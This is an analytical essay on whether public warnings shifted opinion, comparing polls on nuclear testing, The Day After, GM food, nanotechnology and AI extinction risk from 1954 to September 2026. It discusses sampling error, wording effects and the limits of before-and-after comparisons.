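In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test, code-named Bravo, scattered radioactive dust, or fallout, over a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the crew later died. Scientists outside the government published warnings that fallout would damage health and heredity, and campaigners demanded an end to testing. Graham collected 42 national and 18 state polls on the subject, with an average sample of about 1,500. At that size, a difference of less than about four points between two polls may be due to chance.

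The table sets some of these polls beside the events that came before them. The last three were taken in Minnesota only.

| Date of poll | What had happened | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1954 | The Bravo test, a month before | Call off the remaining hydrogen bomb tests, or go ahead? | 71% go ahead |
| March 1955 | A year of argument over fallout | Continue hydrogen bomb tests, or stop now? | 80% continue |
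| February 1956 | The Russell–Einstein Manifesto, July 1955 | The same | 83% continue |
| May 1958 | Pauling's petition, January 1958; a Soviet call for all countries to stop | Hold this year's tests in the Pacific, or cancel them? | 62% hold, 24% cancel |
| March 1960 | More than a year in which neither superpower tested | Start testing again this year? | 28% good idea, 51% poor idea |
| September 1961 | The Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed | Approve of America's decision? | 89% approve |

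The 1955 and 1956 polls offer the clearest comparison because the National Opinion Research Center, an academic polling organisation, used identical wording in both. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto came out between them, and support for testing rose by three points, which could be due to chance. Two polls eleven months apart can rule out a large drop in support for testing, but not a small one or a change in opinion on something the pollsters didn't ask about.

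The pollsters also asked the 80 per cent who wanted to continue testing whether it would be a good idea for all countries, including Russia, to sign an agreement to stop. Of these, 62 per cent said yes, which is half of the whole sample. Adding the 15 per cent who wanted America to stop anyway gives 65 per cent in favour of a mutual ban. Gallup got a similar result in April 1957, when 64 per cent said the United States should stop if every other country did and 28 per cent said it should not, according to the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, an American alliance of arms control groups.

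Campaigners and historians have often missed this distinction. PeaceVoice, which distributes commentary on peace and disarmament, reports that in 1957 and 1958 support was 63 per cent in the United States for a test ban, 76 per cent in Britain for an agreement to end tests, 89 per cent in Japan for a worldwide ban on testing and manufacture, and 90 per cent in New Delhi for a unilateral American halt. These figures measure support for different policies, and most Americans rejected the one endorsed in New Delhi. In Graham's view, Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, made the reverse mistake by letting a popular proposal sound like an unpopular unilateral halt.

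The political scientist Eugene Rosi, whose work in the 1960s became the standard source on these polls, noticed that people answered the two kinds of question differently but still concluded that opinion was volatile. Graham argues that opinion was fairly stable from 1946 to 1963 if the two kinds are separated, with an average of 60 per cent for continued testing and 67 per cent for a mutual ban. However, his averages combine questions with different wordings, and he leaves out several polls that he thinks measured something else, an omission that makes the figures look steadier. He gives reasons for leaving out each one, but a critic could fairly say that he decided what counted as the same opinion after seeing the answers. His distinction between the two kinds of question is more convincing than his averages because the 1955 and 1956 polls asked the same people both questions.

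Public opinion on nuclear testing shifted most when governments changed their policies. In May 1958, four months after Pauling's petition, a clear majority of Minnesotans still wanted that year's tests to go ahead. By March 1960, when President Eisenhower had suspended testing, half thought it would be a poor idea to start again. Graham found no other poll between 1945 and 1963 in which a majority opposed American testing in the atmosphere. The two Minnesota questions differ, since it is easier to oppose restarting tests than to demand their end. Soviet tests don't fully explain the later return of support for testing, because majorities in several 1961 polls favoured new American tests before the Soviet ones began. But the near-unanimous approval that September came after the Soviet Union had broken the pause and the United States had responded.

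The views of educated people also suggest that the government led opinion. Until Eisenhower changed his position in 1957, they supported testing more than the general public did and were especially unimpressed by the argument about fallout. Once he began to favour a ban, they supported one more than the general public did. Under Zaller's theory, attentive people should pick up a change in the official line first. If scientists had been leading opinion, the college-educated, who were the most likely to read them, would probably have turned against testing before the president did.

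The scientists can claim more credit for what people knew. In March 1955, 17 per cent of Americans could explain what fallout was, and by November 1961, 56 per cent could. Graham calls this the largest gain in knowledge on any nuclear issue. Six years of warnings must have contributed, but the second poll also came just after a series of Soviet atmospheric tests whose fallout received heavy news coverage. Changes in concern are harder to trace. In April 1957, 52 per cent thought fallout from the tests was a real danger. In November 1961, 61 per cent did not think there was enough fallout in the air to be a danger at the time. The first question was about the tests and the second about the air, so the two figures don't show whether concern rose or fell.

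Nuclear testing remained a low priority for the public throughout. When pollsters read out a list of issues or asked directly about testing, about a third of people on average said it interested them. When pollsters asked people to name the most important problem without a list, between 1 and 5 per cent mentioned testing. In four Gallup polls in 1959, the figure was 1 per cent in the first three and 3 per cent in the last. The historian Paul Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) describes "a full-blown fallout scare" that "pervaded the nation" in the same years. The polls and Boyer's account can both be right, because marches, petitions and editorials show what a committed minority felt, and fewer than one American in ten has ever joined a mass demonstration.

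Some people did oppose testing for the reason the scientists gave. Of the Minnesotans who wanted to cancel the 1958 tests, 44 per cent cited fallout and its effects on health. These people made up about 11 per cent of everyone interviewed. Graham estimates that roughly 10 to 20 per cent gave fallout as their reason for opposing tests or supporting a ban in state and national polls from 1958 to 1963. This sizeable minority may have contributed to the 1963 treaty, but a majority already supported a mutual ban in 1955, when only one American in six could explain what fallout was.

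Distrust of Russia kept that majority from demanding an American halt. In April 1957, 87 per cent of Minnesotans said the United States could not count on Russia to stop testing if America did, and in July 80 per cent said Russia would not keep to an agreement even with supervision. Many people evidently thought a ban desirable but a Soviet promise worthless, so a warning about radiation could increase support for a ban without changing their view of Soviet promises.

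### *The Day After* and the nuclear freeze, 1982–84

Unlike the earlier episodes, *The Day After* was a warning with a known date that people could either watch or miss. ABC announced the broadcast well in advance, so researchers could interview people beforehand. *Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) surveyed households two weeks before the film and the same people again afterwards. Among other things, it measured how prominent nuclear war was in people's minds and whether they believed their own political actions could help prevent it.

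Newspaper reports of several opinion polls had suggested that the film made little difference. Schofield and Pavelchak concluded the opposite. The findings probably differ because the polls asked about too few things. A poll that asked only about policy would show no change in someone who supported arms control both before and after the film, even if she now thought about nuclear war far more often or had decided that writing to her senator was worth the trouble.

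The panel design also has weaknesses. Viewers chose to watch, and people who were already becoming more anxious may have been the most likely to watch. Comparing each person's answers with their earlier ones controls for fixed differences between people, such as a lifelong interest in politics, but not for changes already under way. Repeated interviews can also make people think about a subject they would otherwise have ignored.

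The film's effect is even harder to separate from that of the publicity around it. According to Overpeck (2012), the broadcast generated weeks of coverage, and millions of people who never saw the film must have read or argued about it. In May 1985, researchers at a meeting of psychologists in Chicago reported that people who had not watched the film had become more favourable towards nuclear warfare, while viewers had not. They suggested that the surrounding discussion may have made non-viewers think about nuclear war too, but that their thoughts were less negative without the film's images.

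Most other studies did not find this pattern, although some of Schofield and Pavelchak's early data supported it. If the pattern were real, a researcher who looked only at viewers would see no change and conclude that the film had failed. One who subtracted the non-viewers' change from the viewers', as in the invented example of North and South, would credit the film with an anti-nuclear effect, when it had only protected viewers from the effects of its own publicity. The subtraction works only if the comparison group is unaffected, and a television event discussed for weeks affects almost everyone.

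The American Psychiatric Association, the American Academy of Pediatrics and ABC had warned that the film could cause psychological distress, but researchers who interviewed parents of children aged 3 to 18 the next night found that it had not been very upsetting overall. Older children were more upset than younger ones. A survey so soon after the film would have detected widespread panic, but not worry that grew over the following months.

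The film had limited room to raise support for arms control, because most people already agreed with the campaigners. The nuclear freeze movement wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to jointly stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 nearly a million people marched against nuclear weapons in New York. *Nuclear Protest Movements*, an encyclopedia article, reports that polls put support for the freeze at 70 per cent or more and that a majority of voters backed it that autumn. This was a year before either the film or Sagan's article on nuclear winter. Lawrence Wittner's *The Power of Protest* puts support at 70 to 80 per cent in the 1980s.

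Suppose that 75 per cent of adults supported a freeze before the broadcast and that half of all adults watched. If the film converted one in ten of the viewers who did not already support a freeze, national support would rise by 0.5 × 25 × 0.1, or a little over one point, which is too small a change for an ordinary poll to detect. The flat polls after the broadcast could therefore mean either that the film changed nobody's mind on the freeze or that it was fairly persuasive among the few people it could still persuade.

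The freeze majority also did not depend on a new warning from scientists. It resembles the 65 per cent who had supported a mutual test ban in the mid-1950s, and the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers found that support for limiting or banning tests ran between 61 and 85 per cent in all but one of the polls it had collected up to 1994. For its *1982 Chicago Council Survey* (1983), the Chicago Council on Foreign Relations interviewed 1,547 adults and 341 prominent people in government, business, the media and elsewhere. On arms control, the prominent people's views were closer to the general public's than to the Reagan administration's. Someone who already held this view and heard it from many respected people would have had little reason to change it because of what another scientist said.

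Sagan's warning is harder to assess than the film. Schofield and Pavelchak's first interviews took place about a week after his article came out, so their baseline already included any immediate effect of the article, along with the effect of early publicity for the film, which Powell says was controversial well before it aired. A change between the two interviews can't be attributed to the article's first appearance, which helps isolate the film's effect but means the study can't show how Sagan's warning affected opinion. *Public mood* (1984), a survey analysis published in *Foreign Affairs*, reported that the public thought nobody could win or survive a nuclear war, disliked communism, and did not want to confront the Soviet Union over it. Sagan would have agreed with the first opinion, but much of the public had been asking for a freeze since before he published his theory.

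## Polls before and after: genetic engineering and nanotechnology

The European Commission's Eurobarometer, which interviews about 1,000 people in each member state, asked about biotechnology in 1991, 1993, 1996, 1999, 2002 and 2005. It therefore has polls from before and after Prince Charles's articles on GM food in June 1998 and June 1999, and Arpad Pusztai's claim in August 1998 that GM potatoes had harmed rats. There were hardly any polls on nanotechnology before the "grey goo" headlines of April 2003, and when pollsters did start asking, most people did not know what it was.

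### Britain before and after the 1999 storm

*The media and genetically modified foods* (Frewer, Miles and Marsh, 2002) came closest to measuring the effect of the heavy coverage in spring 1999, because it recorded people's attitudes before, during and after it. People thought GM food riskier while the coverage was heavy and less risky once it eased. Their view of the food's benefits also worsened, and did not recover. Their trust in the regulators responsible for protecting them did not change.

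Frewer and colleagues read this as support for the theory of social amplification of risk, because perceived risk followed the coverage as the theory predicts. But HSE (2001), a study of British risk reporting in early 1999 published by the Health and Safety Executive, concluded that the theory raises useful questions without fully explaining how the media affect people. The theory also can't show which signal mattered, since the Prince, Pusztai, the campaign groups and the newspapers were all part of the same coverage.

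Two longer series cover the years around the controversy. *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers* (James and Marks, 2006) uses the British answers from the Commission's 1996, 1999 and 2002 surveys, each with more than 1,300 respondents. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports the results of polls by MORI, a British firm that later became part of Ipsos.

| Answer | Source | Late 1996 | June 1998 | Late 1999 | 2002 | Feb 2003 | July–Sept 2003 |
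|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology will improve life | James and Marks | 47% | | 31% | 32% | | |
| Using it in food or crops is too risky | James and Marks | 72% | | 56% | 50% | | |
| Support GM food | Ipsos | 31% | 22% | | | 14% | 13% |
| Neither support nor oppose | Ipsos | 16% | 15% | | | 25% | 39% |
| Oppose GM food | Ipsos | 50% | 58% | | | 56% | 36% |

The figures on benefit match Frewer and colleagues' findings. The share who expected biotechnology to improve life fell by 16 points between 1996 and 1999 and was still down three years later. Support for GM food more than halved and stayed low, even as opposition faded. By late summer 2003 the largest group neither supported nor opposed it, so opponents who softened had mostly become indifferent.

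The figures on risk are harder to reconcile. Frewer and colleagues found that perceived risk rose and fell within months, while the share of people calling biotechnology in food too risky dropped by 16 points over a period that included the controversy. Two surveys three years apart would miss a short-lived rise, and this may fully explain the difference. More people may also have stopped giving firm answers of any kind, and the European data below provide some evidence of this.

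James and Marks counted people as trusting those who manage biotechnology's risks if they expected any of industry, universities or government to tell the truth about it. That share fell from 40 to 34 per cent between 1996 and 1999, a statistically significant drop. When the three institutions were taken separately, only trust in government fell significantly, and the questionnaire had replaced "public authorities" with "national government bodies". Part of the fall may therefore come from the wording, and Frewer and colleagues may still be right that trust in regulators held steady.

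Trust then rose to 50 per cent in 2002. This surprised James and Marks, because trust is usually thought to be quick to lose and slow to regain. They suggest that people who know some science discount alarming reports once no harm appears, and knowledgeable people were more trusting in all three surveys. This could explain a return to the 1996 level, but not a rise to ten points above it, since scores on the science quiz had not improved. Most of the increase was in trust in universities, which rose from 27 per cent in 1999 to 45 per cent in 2002.

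The drop in opposition during 2003 should also be interpreted with caution. MORI used the same wording in February, June and late summer, and found 56, 46 and 36 per cent opposed. The last survey came just after *GM Nation?*, a government-sponsored public debate, but it also put the question after several others about risk, which may have affected the answers. In that survey, 51 per cent placed themselves in the top two steps of a five-step scale of concern about GM food, so many people were evidently concerned about it without being ready to say they opposed it.

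Polling by Mintel, a market research firm, came closer to measuring salience. Just Food reports that the share of adults who named GM food as their most worrying food issue rose from 36 per cent in 1998 to 47 per cent eight months later, in 1999. This is probably the clearest sign that the controversy changed what people worried about. But people could choose only one top worry, so the rise could also reflect fading fears about beef.

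### Was Britain unusual?

If the British warnings and press campaigns moved opinion a great deal, opinion should have moved further in Britain than in countries without them. Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, makes this comparison possible using the Commission's survey questions on whether GM food was useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether governments and others should encourage it. Gaskell found that only three combinations of answers were common. Supporters thought GM food useful, safe and acceptable. Risk-tolerant supporters thought it risky but worth having anyway. Opponents thought it useless, risky and wrong.

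Among people who fitted one of these patterns, opponents rose from 39 per cent in 1996 to 53 per cent in 1999, which is the change later writers usually quote. Among everyone interviewed, opponents rose only from 20 to 24 per cent. The two kinds of supporter together fell from 32 to 21 per cent, and people who fitted none of the patterns rose from 48 to 55 per cent. In net terms, about four of the 11 points that support lost went to opposition and seven to no clear view. The same thing happened in the British polls.

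Allum, Bauer and colleagues' *Biotechnology and the European public* dates the second survey to November 1999, nine months after the British controversy. Opponents then made up 53 per cent of Britons with a settled view, the same as in Belgium and in the EU as a whole, compared with 65 per cent in France and Denmark and 81 per cent in Greece. Britain had also changed little relative to its neighbours. In Gaskell's ranking of the fifteen member states from least to most favourable to biotechnology, it was eighth in 1996 and seventh in 1999.

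This is evidence against a large effect specific to Britain, but not against a small one. Other countries had their own scares and campaigns, and all had been affected by mad cow disease and the mixed shipments of American soya. Greece moved furthest towards opposition, and Gaskell thinks this may be because of an intensive national campaign that led supermarkets to boycott GM food. Germans became relatively more favourable while their government was backing the biotechnology industry.

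In 2002 Martin Bauer, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, compared British newspaper coverage from 1973 to 1999 with the surveys of 1996 and 1999. He concluded that coverage had taught newspaper readers to see medical biotechnology as good and farm biotechnology as bad. Marks (2007), in *Mass media framing of biotechnology*, notes that opinion polls around the world show much the same split, which makes it hard to attribute the split to the British press in particular. In Gaskell's survey, people in all fifteen countries favoured genetic testing and GM medicines, and GM food was the least popular application everywhere except Finland. Journalists and readers may simply have reached the same judgement about which uses were worth having.

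The European trend did not last. Scoop's *Research shows Euros more optimistic about biotech* reports that by 2002 support for GM food had risen in most member states, but not in France, Italy or the Netherlands, and that most Europeans still did not support it.

### Looking for the Prince

The first of Prince Charles's articles appeared in the *Daily Telegraph* on 8 June 1998. MORI was interviewing from 6 to 8 June, so nearly all its respondents answered before they could have read it. In that poll, 58 per cent already opposed GM food, eight points more than in December 1996. None of MORI's later polls in the table found a higher figure. If the Prince had lastingly raised opposition, the February 2003 figure should have been above 58 per cent, but it was 56 per cent. He could still have contributed to a temporary rise in 1999, when MORI's series has a gap.

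The cause of the earlier increase is unclear. The immediate shock of mad cow disease, a popular explanation, is already part of the baseline, because the government announced the link with a human brain disease in March 1996, before the first poll. The change from telephone to face-to-face interviews could account for some of the increase. Other possible causes include the campaign groups and the supermarket chain Iceland, which dropped GM ingredients from its own-label food in April 1998. Gaskell notes that a member of Greenpeace ran the chain.

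After June 1998, events came too close together for any poll to separate their effects. Durant and Lindsey list English Nature, the government's conservation adviser, calling for a three-year moratorium on commercial planting in July, and the House of Commons restaurants banning GM food in August, the month Pusztai appeared on television. The Prince's second article appeared on 1 June 1999, less than two weeks after a widely reported study in which pollen from GM maize harmed monarch butterfly larvae. Only a panel survey that recorded which newspapers people read could have isolated his readers, and even then it would have been hard to separate the effect of his article from that of the *Daily Mail*'s campaign against GM food, which had been running since February.

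The Prince's argument may also have limited his effect. In 1998 he said that genetic modification took mankind into realms that belong to God. When Gaskell's survey asked Europeans whether GM food threatened the natural order, 90 per cent of opponents agreed, as did 65 per cent of risk-tolerant supporters and half of outright supporters. Most people already felt much as the Prince did. Such a warning can encourage people who agree with it, and may make them more willing to say so, but it has few people left to convert.

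Supermarkets are more likely to have changed beliefs than a prince's warning that something might be wrong, because they seemed to be admitting it. After Iceland withdrew GM products, other chains did the same, mainly to protect their competitive position, according to Gaskell. But people in his focus groups took the withdrawals as proof that they had been "eating these unsafe things for years and nobody told us".

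### The Nobel laureates' letter

In a letter on 30 June 2016, 107 Nobel laureates called on Greenpeace to end its campaign against GM crops, particularly golden rice, a variety engineered to supply vitamin A. The letter was meant to reassure people about a technology rather than warn them.

Polls in the United States moved the other way. In May and early June 2016, before the letter was released, the Pew Research Center found that 39 per cent of people thought GM food was worse for health than other food. In spring 2018 the figure was 49 per cent. That rules out a large and lasting shift in the laureates' favour, but it does not show that the letter backfired. A month after its release the United States passed a law requiring companies to disclose GM ingredients, and shoppers were seeing more and more packets labelled as free of them. Few people would have read the letter, which was addressed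 to Greenpeace and to governments.

Even among those who did hear of it, the laureates' signatures could do little to reassure people who thought the science itself was unfinished. In a 2014 Pew survey, 88 per cent of the members of a large American scientific society thought GM food safe to eat, compared with 37 per cent of the public, and about two-thirds of the public believed that scientists did not clearly understand the health effects of GM food.

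Dan Kahan of Yale Law School, writing for his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, raised a more basic objection. He argued that surveys of ordinary Americans about the risks of GM food are not valid, because Americans have no opinions on the subject and eat the food in huge quantities. If he is right, both of Pew's figures are partly reactions to an unfamiliar phrase in a question. Something must still have caused the ten-point rise, but it might be as minor as the new labels.

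### Nanotechnology: polling people who had not heard of it

The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering commissioned a survey of about 1,000 people for their inquiry into nanotechnology for the British government. The research company BMRB carried it out in January 2004, nine months after newspapers reported that Prince Charles feared grey goo. Only 29 per cent had heard of nanotechnology, and 19 per cent could offer a definition, right or wrong. Of those who could, 68 per cent thought it would improve life and 4 per cent thought it would make things worse.

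In a sample of that size, 4 per cent of 19 per cent is about eight people. Some respondents who could not define the word may have vaguely feared it, and BMRB's question would have missed them. But even if all eight were pessimistic because of the grey goo headlines, the warning would have affected fewer than one Briton in a hundred.

BMRB had no earlier British survey to compare with. The closest thing to a before-and-after test is the Commission's survey series, which asked about nanotechnology in 2002 and 2005. Across the EU, the share expecting it to improve life rose from about 29 to 40 per cent, while the share expecting it to make life worse stayed at around 5 per cent. Most respondents lived in countries where the Prince's remarks would have made little impression, so a small British reaction might not show in the EU figures.

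Cobb and Macoubrie's *Public perceptions about nanotechnology* (2004) reported the first representative survey of Americans on the subject. More than four in five of the 1,536 adults interviewed by telephone had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. When pressed for a view, 40 per cent expected the benefits to exceed the risks and 22 per cent expected the reverse. Respondents were also more hopeful than worried. They most often chose the loss of privacy to tiny surveillance devices as the most important danger to avoid, ahead of any danger resembling the runaway swarm in Crichton's *Prey*.

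*U.S. Public Sensible About Nanotechnology* (2004), a press release from the Foresight Institute, a think tank that promotes the field, said that the survey showed a "remarkably accurate understanding" of benefits and drawbacks. That description is generous, because most respondents had not heard of nanotechnology before the interview. They were probably drawing on their favourable opinion of science in general.

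A survey of this kind is also a poor way to measure how *Prey* affected its readers. If one American adult in a hundred had read it by then, the sample would include about 15 readers, and a percentage based on 15 people has a margin of error of about 25 points. People who choose a thriller about nanotechnology are also likely to be more interested in science than other people, so a comparison with non-readers would mix the book's effect with that existing interest.

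Awareness of nanotechnology grew very little afterwards. Peter D. Hart Research Associates, an American polling firm, polled about 1,000 adults a year from 2006 to 2009 for the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research programme in Washington. In each poll, roughly seven in ten or more had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. In 2009, Terre Satterfield and colleagues pooled 22 surveys from several countries and found that people who saw greater benefits outnumbered those who saw greater risks by three to one, with about 44 per cent unsure. Because so many people were unsure, they inferred that opinion could still change a great deal.

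Some reviews of the subject make the evidence look broader than it is by pooling studies that overlap. Multimedia Research's *Nanotechnology and the Public*, prepared for American museums, points out that several of the published studies analyse the same data. The surveys also find that people who say they know about nanotechnology like it more. This doesn't show that opinion will improve as knowledge spreads, because enthusiasts are the ones who seek the knowledge out. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009) therefore tested that prediction experimentally.

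The Prince's actual concerns had more public support than the grey goo scenario. In *Informed Public Perceptions of Nanotechnology and Trust in Government* (Macoubrie, 2005), American participants gave their views after a short briefing on the technology. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology and Public Attitudes* (2005), they welcomed its medical and other uses, but worried that too little research had gone into its long-term effects on health and the environment, and wanted assurance that government and industry could manage the risks. The Prince had raised much the same points in his July 2004 article, but there is no reason to think that the participants had read it.

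Prince Charles's vivid warning about nanotechnology had little visible effect, partly because seven in ten Britons did not know the word. The result seems more puzzling if one assumes that his earlier warning about GM food had changed public opinion, but the polls give little support for that. Opposition to GM food was already high before he wrote, and Britain ended up near the European average. He had joined an existing argument about food, but there was no such argument about nanotechnology, and two days of headlines did not start one.

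### What differed between GM food and nanotechnology

Comparing the two technologies isn't enough to show which of their many differences mattered, but some comparisons within the GM polls help because they change one thing at a time.

It clearly mattered that people could buy GM food. In 1999 Europeans were neutral about GM crops and opposed to GM food, although the science and many of the critics were the same. Gaskell thinks that food scares had made people sensitive about what they ate and that, without labels, they resented having no choice. But putting a product on sale did not always provoke opposition. Two British supermarket chains introduced a GM tomato paste in 1995–96, labelled as GM and cheaper than ordinary paste, and Durant and Lindsey record that customers received it fairly well. By 2006 the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies had listed more than 200 consumer products whose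 makers said they used nanotechnology, and few shoppers noticed. That spring about a hundred Germans reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano. Investigators found no nanoparticles in it, and the scare passed without opposition like that to GM food in Britain.

Critics of GM food also had an audience ready to believe them. In 1999, 57 per cent of Britons trusted neither industry, universities nor government to tell the truth about biotechnology but did trust someone else, such as a consumer or environmental group. Pusztai had a different kind of authority, that of an insider. *Advocacy Science* recounts that he had spent most of his career at the Rowett Institute and specialised in lectins, the natural insect toxins that the experiment had added to potatoes. On television he complained about the limits of safety testing, and when the institute suspended him,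 he appeared to have been punished for speaking out. Nanotechnology had no comparable insider critic in 2003, and a year later its best-known critic was disowning the headlines about him.

Organised opponents kept public attention on GM food between peaks in media coverage. Greenpeace dumped four tonnes of soya outside Downing Street, the Soil Association promoted organic food as an alternative, and the Conservative Party joined the call for a moratorium. European governments also took up that call when they stopped approving new crops. The Greek case suggests that a campaign can be effective without a famous spokesman like the Prince. Nanotechnology had few organised opponents other than the ETC Group.

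The polls give the most support to the last difference, whether people could see a benefit. Among Europeans with a settled view in 1999, 87 per cent supported using GM bacteria to make medicines, although more than half of those supporters thought it risky. For GM food, support was 47 per cent. In MORI's 2003 survey, 34 per cent said GM food had no benefit at all for them personally, while 20 per cent put the risk to their own health in the top two steps of a seven-step scale. Nanotechnology's benefits were also mostly promises, but the one Americans most wanted was better detection and treatment of disease. People hoping for a cancer test have a reason to accept some risk that shoppers did not have when ordinary tinned soup began to contain GM soya.

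## Polls before and after: artificial intelligence, 2014 to 2026

Pollsters were slow to ask about artificial intelligence, as they had been with nanotechnology. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking warned about AI in late 2014, but the polling company YouGov did not ask Britons about it as a cause of human extinction until 2016. Our World in Data, which publishes long-run statistics, notes that comparable data on opinion about AI over many years is rare because most surveys cover a single point in time. The longest records on extinction are two YouGov series, a British one that starts in 2016 and an American one that starts in April 2023. More polling was available for comparison by the time of the September 2026 warnings, because several American pollsters had asked about AI earlier that year.

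### Britain from 2016 to the safety summit

In the British series, YouGov asks people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing robots or AI rose from 5 per cent in 2016 to 7 per cent in February 2022 and 17 per cent in June 2023, days after the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement on extinction (YouGov 2023). Nuclear war still led at 55 per cent, followed by climate change at 38 and pandemics at 29.

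There is no earlier poll to compare with the 2016 figure, but even if Musk and Hawking had persuaded everyone who chose AI that year, their lasting effect on this measure would have been only one Briton in twenty.

The ten-point rise after February 2022 was real, and AI was the only cause whose share rose. But the launch of ChatGPT, the release of GPT-4, the pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement all came between the two polls, so the polls can't show how much of the rise each event caused.

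In May 2023 YouGov asked Britons what first came to mind when they thought of AI, and 17 per cent gave the risk to humanity's survival. YouGov reports that the figure was 18 per cent when it asked again in time for the AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted that November. Half still thought first of everyday effects such as jobs. Answers to every other question in the survey had also stayed the same for six months, including those showing very low confidence in government and technology companies to handle AI.

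The extinction statement came out on 30 May, so it almost certainly fell between those two surveys, as did the publicity before the summit. If the statement had caused most of the ten-point rise, more people should have thought first of extinction in November than in May, unless the effect had already worn off. More likely, most of the rise came before the statement. This inference is loose, because a person can name AI among three threats to humanity and still think first of her job. YouGov published the second survey in the week of the summit, so it can't show whether the summit had any later effect.

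In YouGov's June 2023 survey, 64 per cent of Britons thought the government should make realistic plans for threats from robots and AI, up 20 points in a year and 37 points since 2016. About 17 points of that rise therefore came between 2016 and 2022, even though hardly anyone then named AI as a likely cause of extinction. Meanwhile, the share who expected a human extinction event in their lifetime stayed at around one in ten. The news of 2023 seems to have changed which disaster people thought of, as agenda-setting theory would predict, without making them think disaster was any closer.

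### The American series, 2023–26

YouGov asks Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The table shows how many were very or somewhat concerned, and lists the main warnings between polls. The late 2024 figure comes from Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and the others from YouGov's own releases.

| Date of poll | Respondents | Concerned | Main warnings since the previous reading |
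|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | No previous reading |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% | Extinction statement, May 2023 |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | None |
| March 2025 | | 37% | None |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% | None |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 |

The first figure can't show how the pause letter affected the public, though writers on AI often quote it as a sign of that. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) records that the company interviewed people on 3 April, five days after the press took up the letter. The sample of more than 20,000 makes the result very precise, but only for that day. Measuring what the letter changed would have required asking the same question before 29 March. YouGov explains that the question was the last of three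 in the poll, and the first two may have affected the answers. Later the same month, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more Americans than AI did.

YouGov asked about concern before the extinction statement and again in November, when concern was three points lower. A change of that size is at the edge of what chance could produce, so the statement may have had no effect, or a small one that had faded by November. A lasting rise of several points is very unlikely.

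By late 2024, concern had fallen to 36 per cent, too large a drop to put down to chance. ChatGPT and the warnings of spring 2023 may have raised concern for a while before people got used to the subject. Changes in the survey around the question may also explain the drop. YouGov asked the question in single-day polls in 2023, but later included it in long surveys. In April 2026 it was the last of 30 published questions, after a list of harms that included deepfakes, weapons and the loss of privacy. People who have just said they are very concerned about several of these may find extinction remote by comparison. The 2023 figures are therefore only roughly comparable with later ones.

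Concern rose again from 37 per cent in March 2025 to 43 per cent in June, although none of the main warnings came in those months. YouGov (2025) shows that Americans had become gloomier about AI in general. The share very concerned about deepfakes rose by five points over the same three months, as did the shares very concerned about dependence on technology, the loss of human creativity and the loss of face-to-face contact. Between December 2024 and June 2025, the share who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34 to 47 per cent. No famous person's warning explains such a broad rise in worry. Wider use of AI and steady news coverage of it are likelier causes.

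The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 is the best test in the series because the polls before and after it were similar long surveys. Concern about extinction was 43 per cent in June 2025 and 45 per cent the following spring (YouGov, 2026). Over the same period, the share expecting AI to be bad for society went from 47 to 46 per cent, and the share very concerned about deepfakes stayed at 63 per cent. Each poll has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the polls could have missed a lasting rise of a few points, but not one of ten. They would also have missed a rise that lasted only a few weeks.

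Other pollsters also found opinion turning against AI well before September 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, in telephone polls, the share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives rose from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent in March 2026. In Australia, the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) found that the share who thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits rose from 52 per cent in 2024 to 64 per cent in 2026. A poll from autumn 2026 will therefore show a large increase in worry since 2024, but much of it will have come before the September warnings.

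### The weeks after 8 September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September is the closest thing AI polling has to a natural experiment, an event that researchers did not arrange but that separates before from after almost as clearly as a planned experiment would. It had a known date and a huge audience, and some earlier polls exist for comparison.

Evan Hubinger had publicly backed Coxon's warnings. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading AI companies to slow down together, and Musk and Sam Altman backed Amodei. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll later that month, 69 per cent of respondents said they had followed the news about companies calling for slower development. A rise in concern that September could be a reaction to any of these people, and the polls can't separate their effects.

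In a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, 63% saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026; Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026). The other main polls are reported in Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), which covers a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the September follow-up to the March survey.

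| Poll | Date, September 2026 | Question | Answer | Earlier answer to the same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | Reported on the 16th | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 63% moderate or higher | None reported |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17th to 20th | What impact is AI having on society? | 39% negative | 36% in August |
| AP-NORC | 24th to 28th | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% too fast | None reported |
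| Quinnipiac | Released on the 30th | Are you concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned | None reported |
| Quinnipiac | Released on the 30th | Will AI do more harm than good in your daily life? | 53% more harm | 55% in March |

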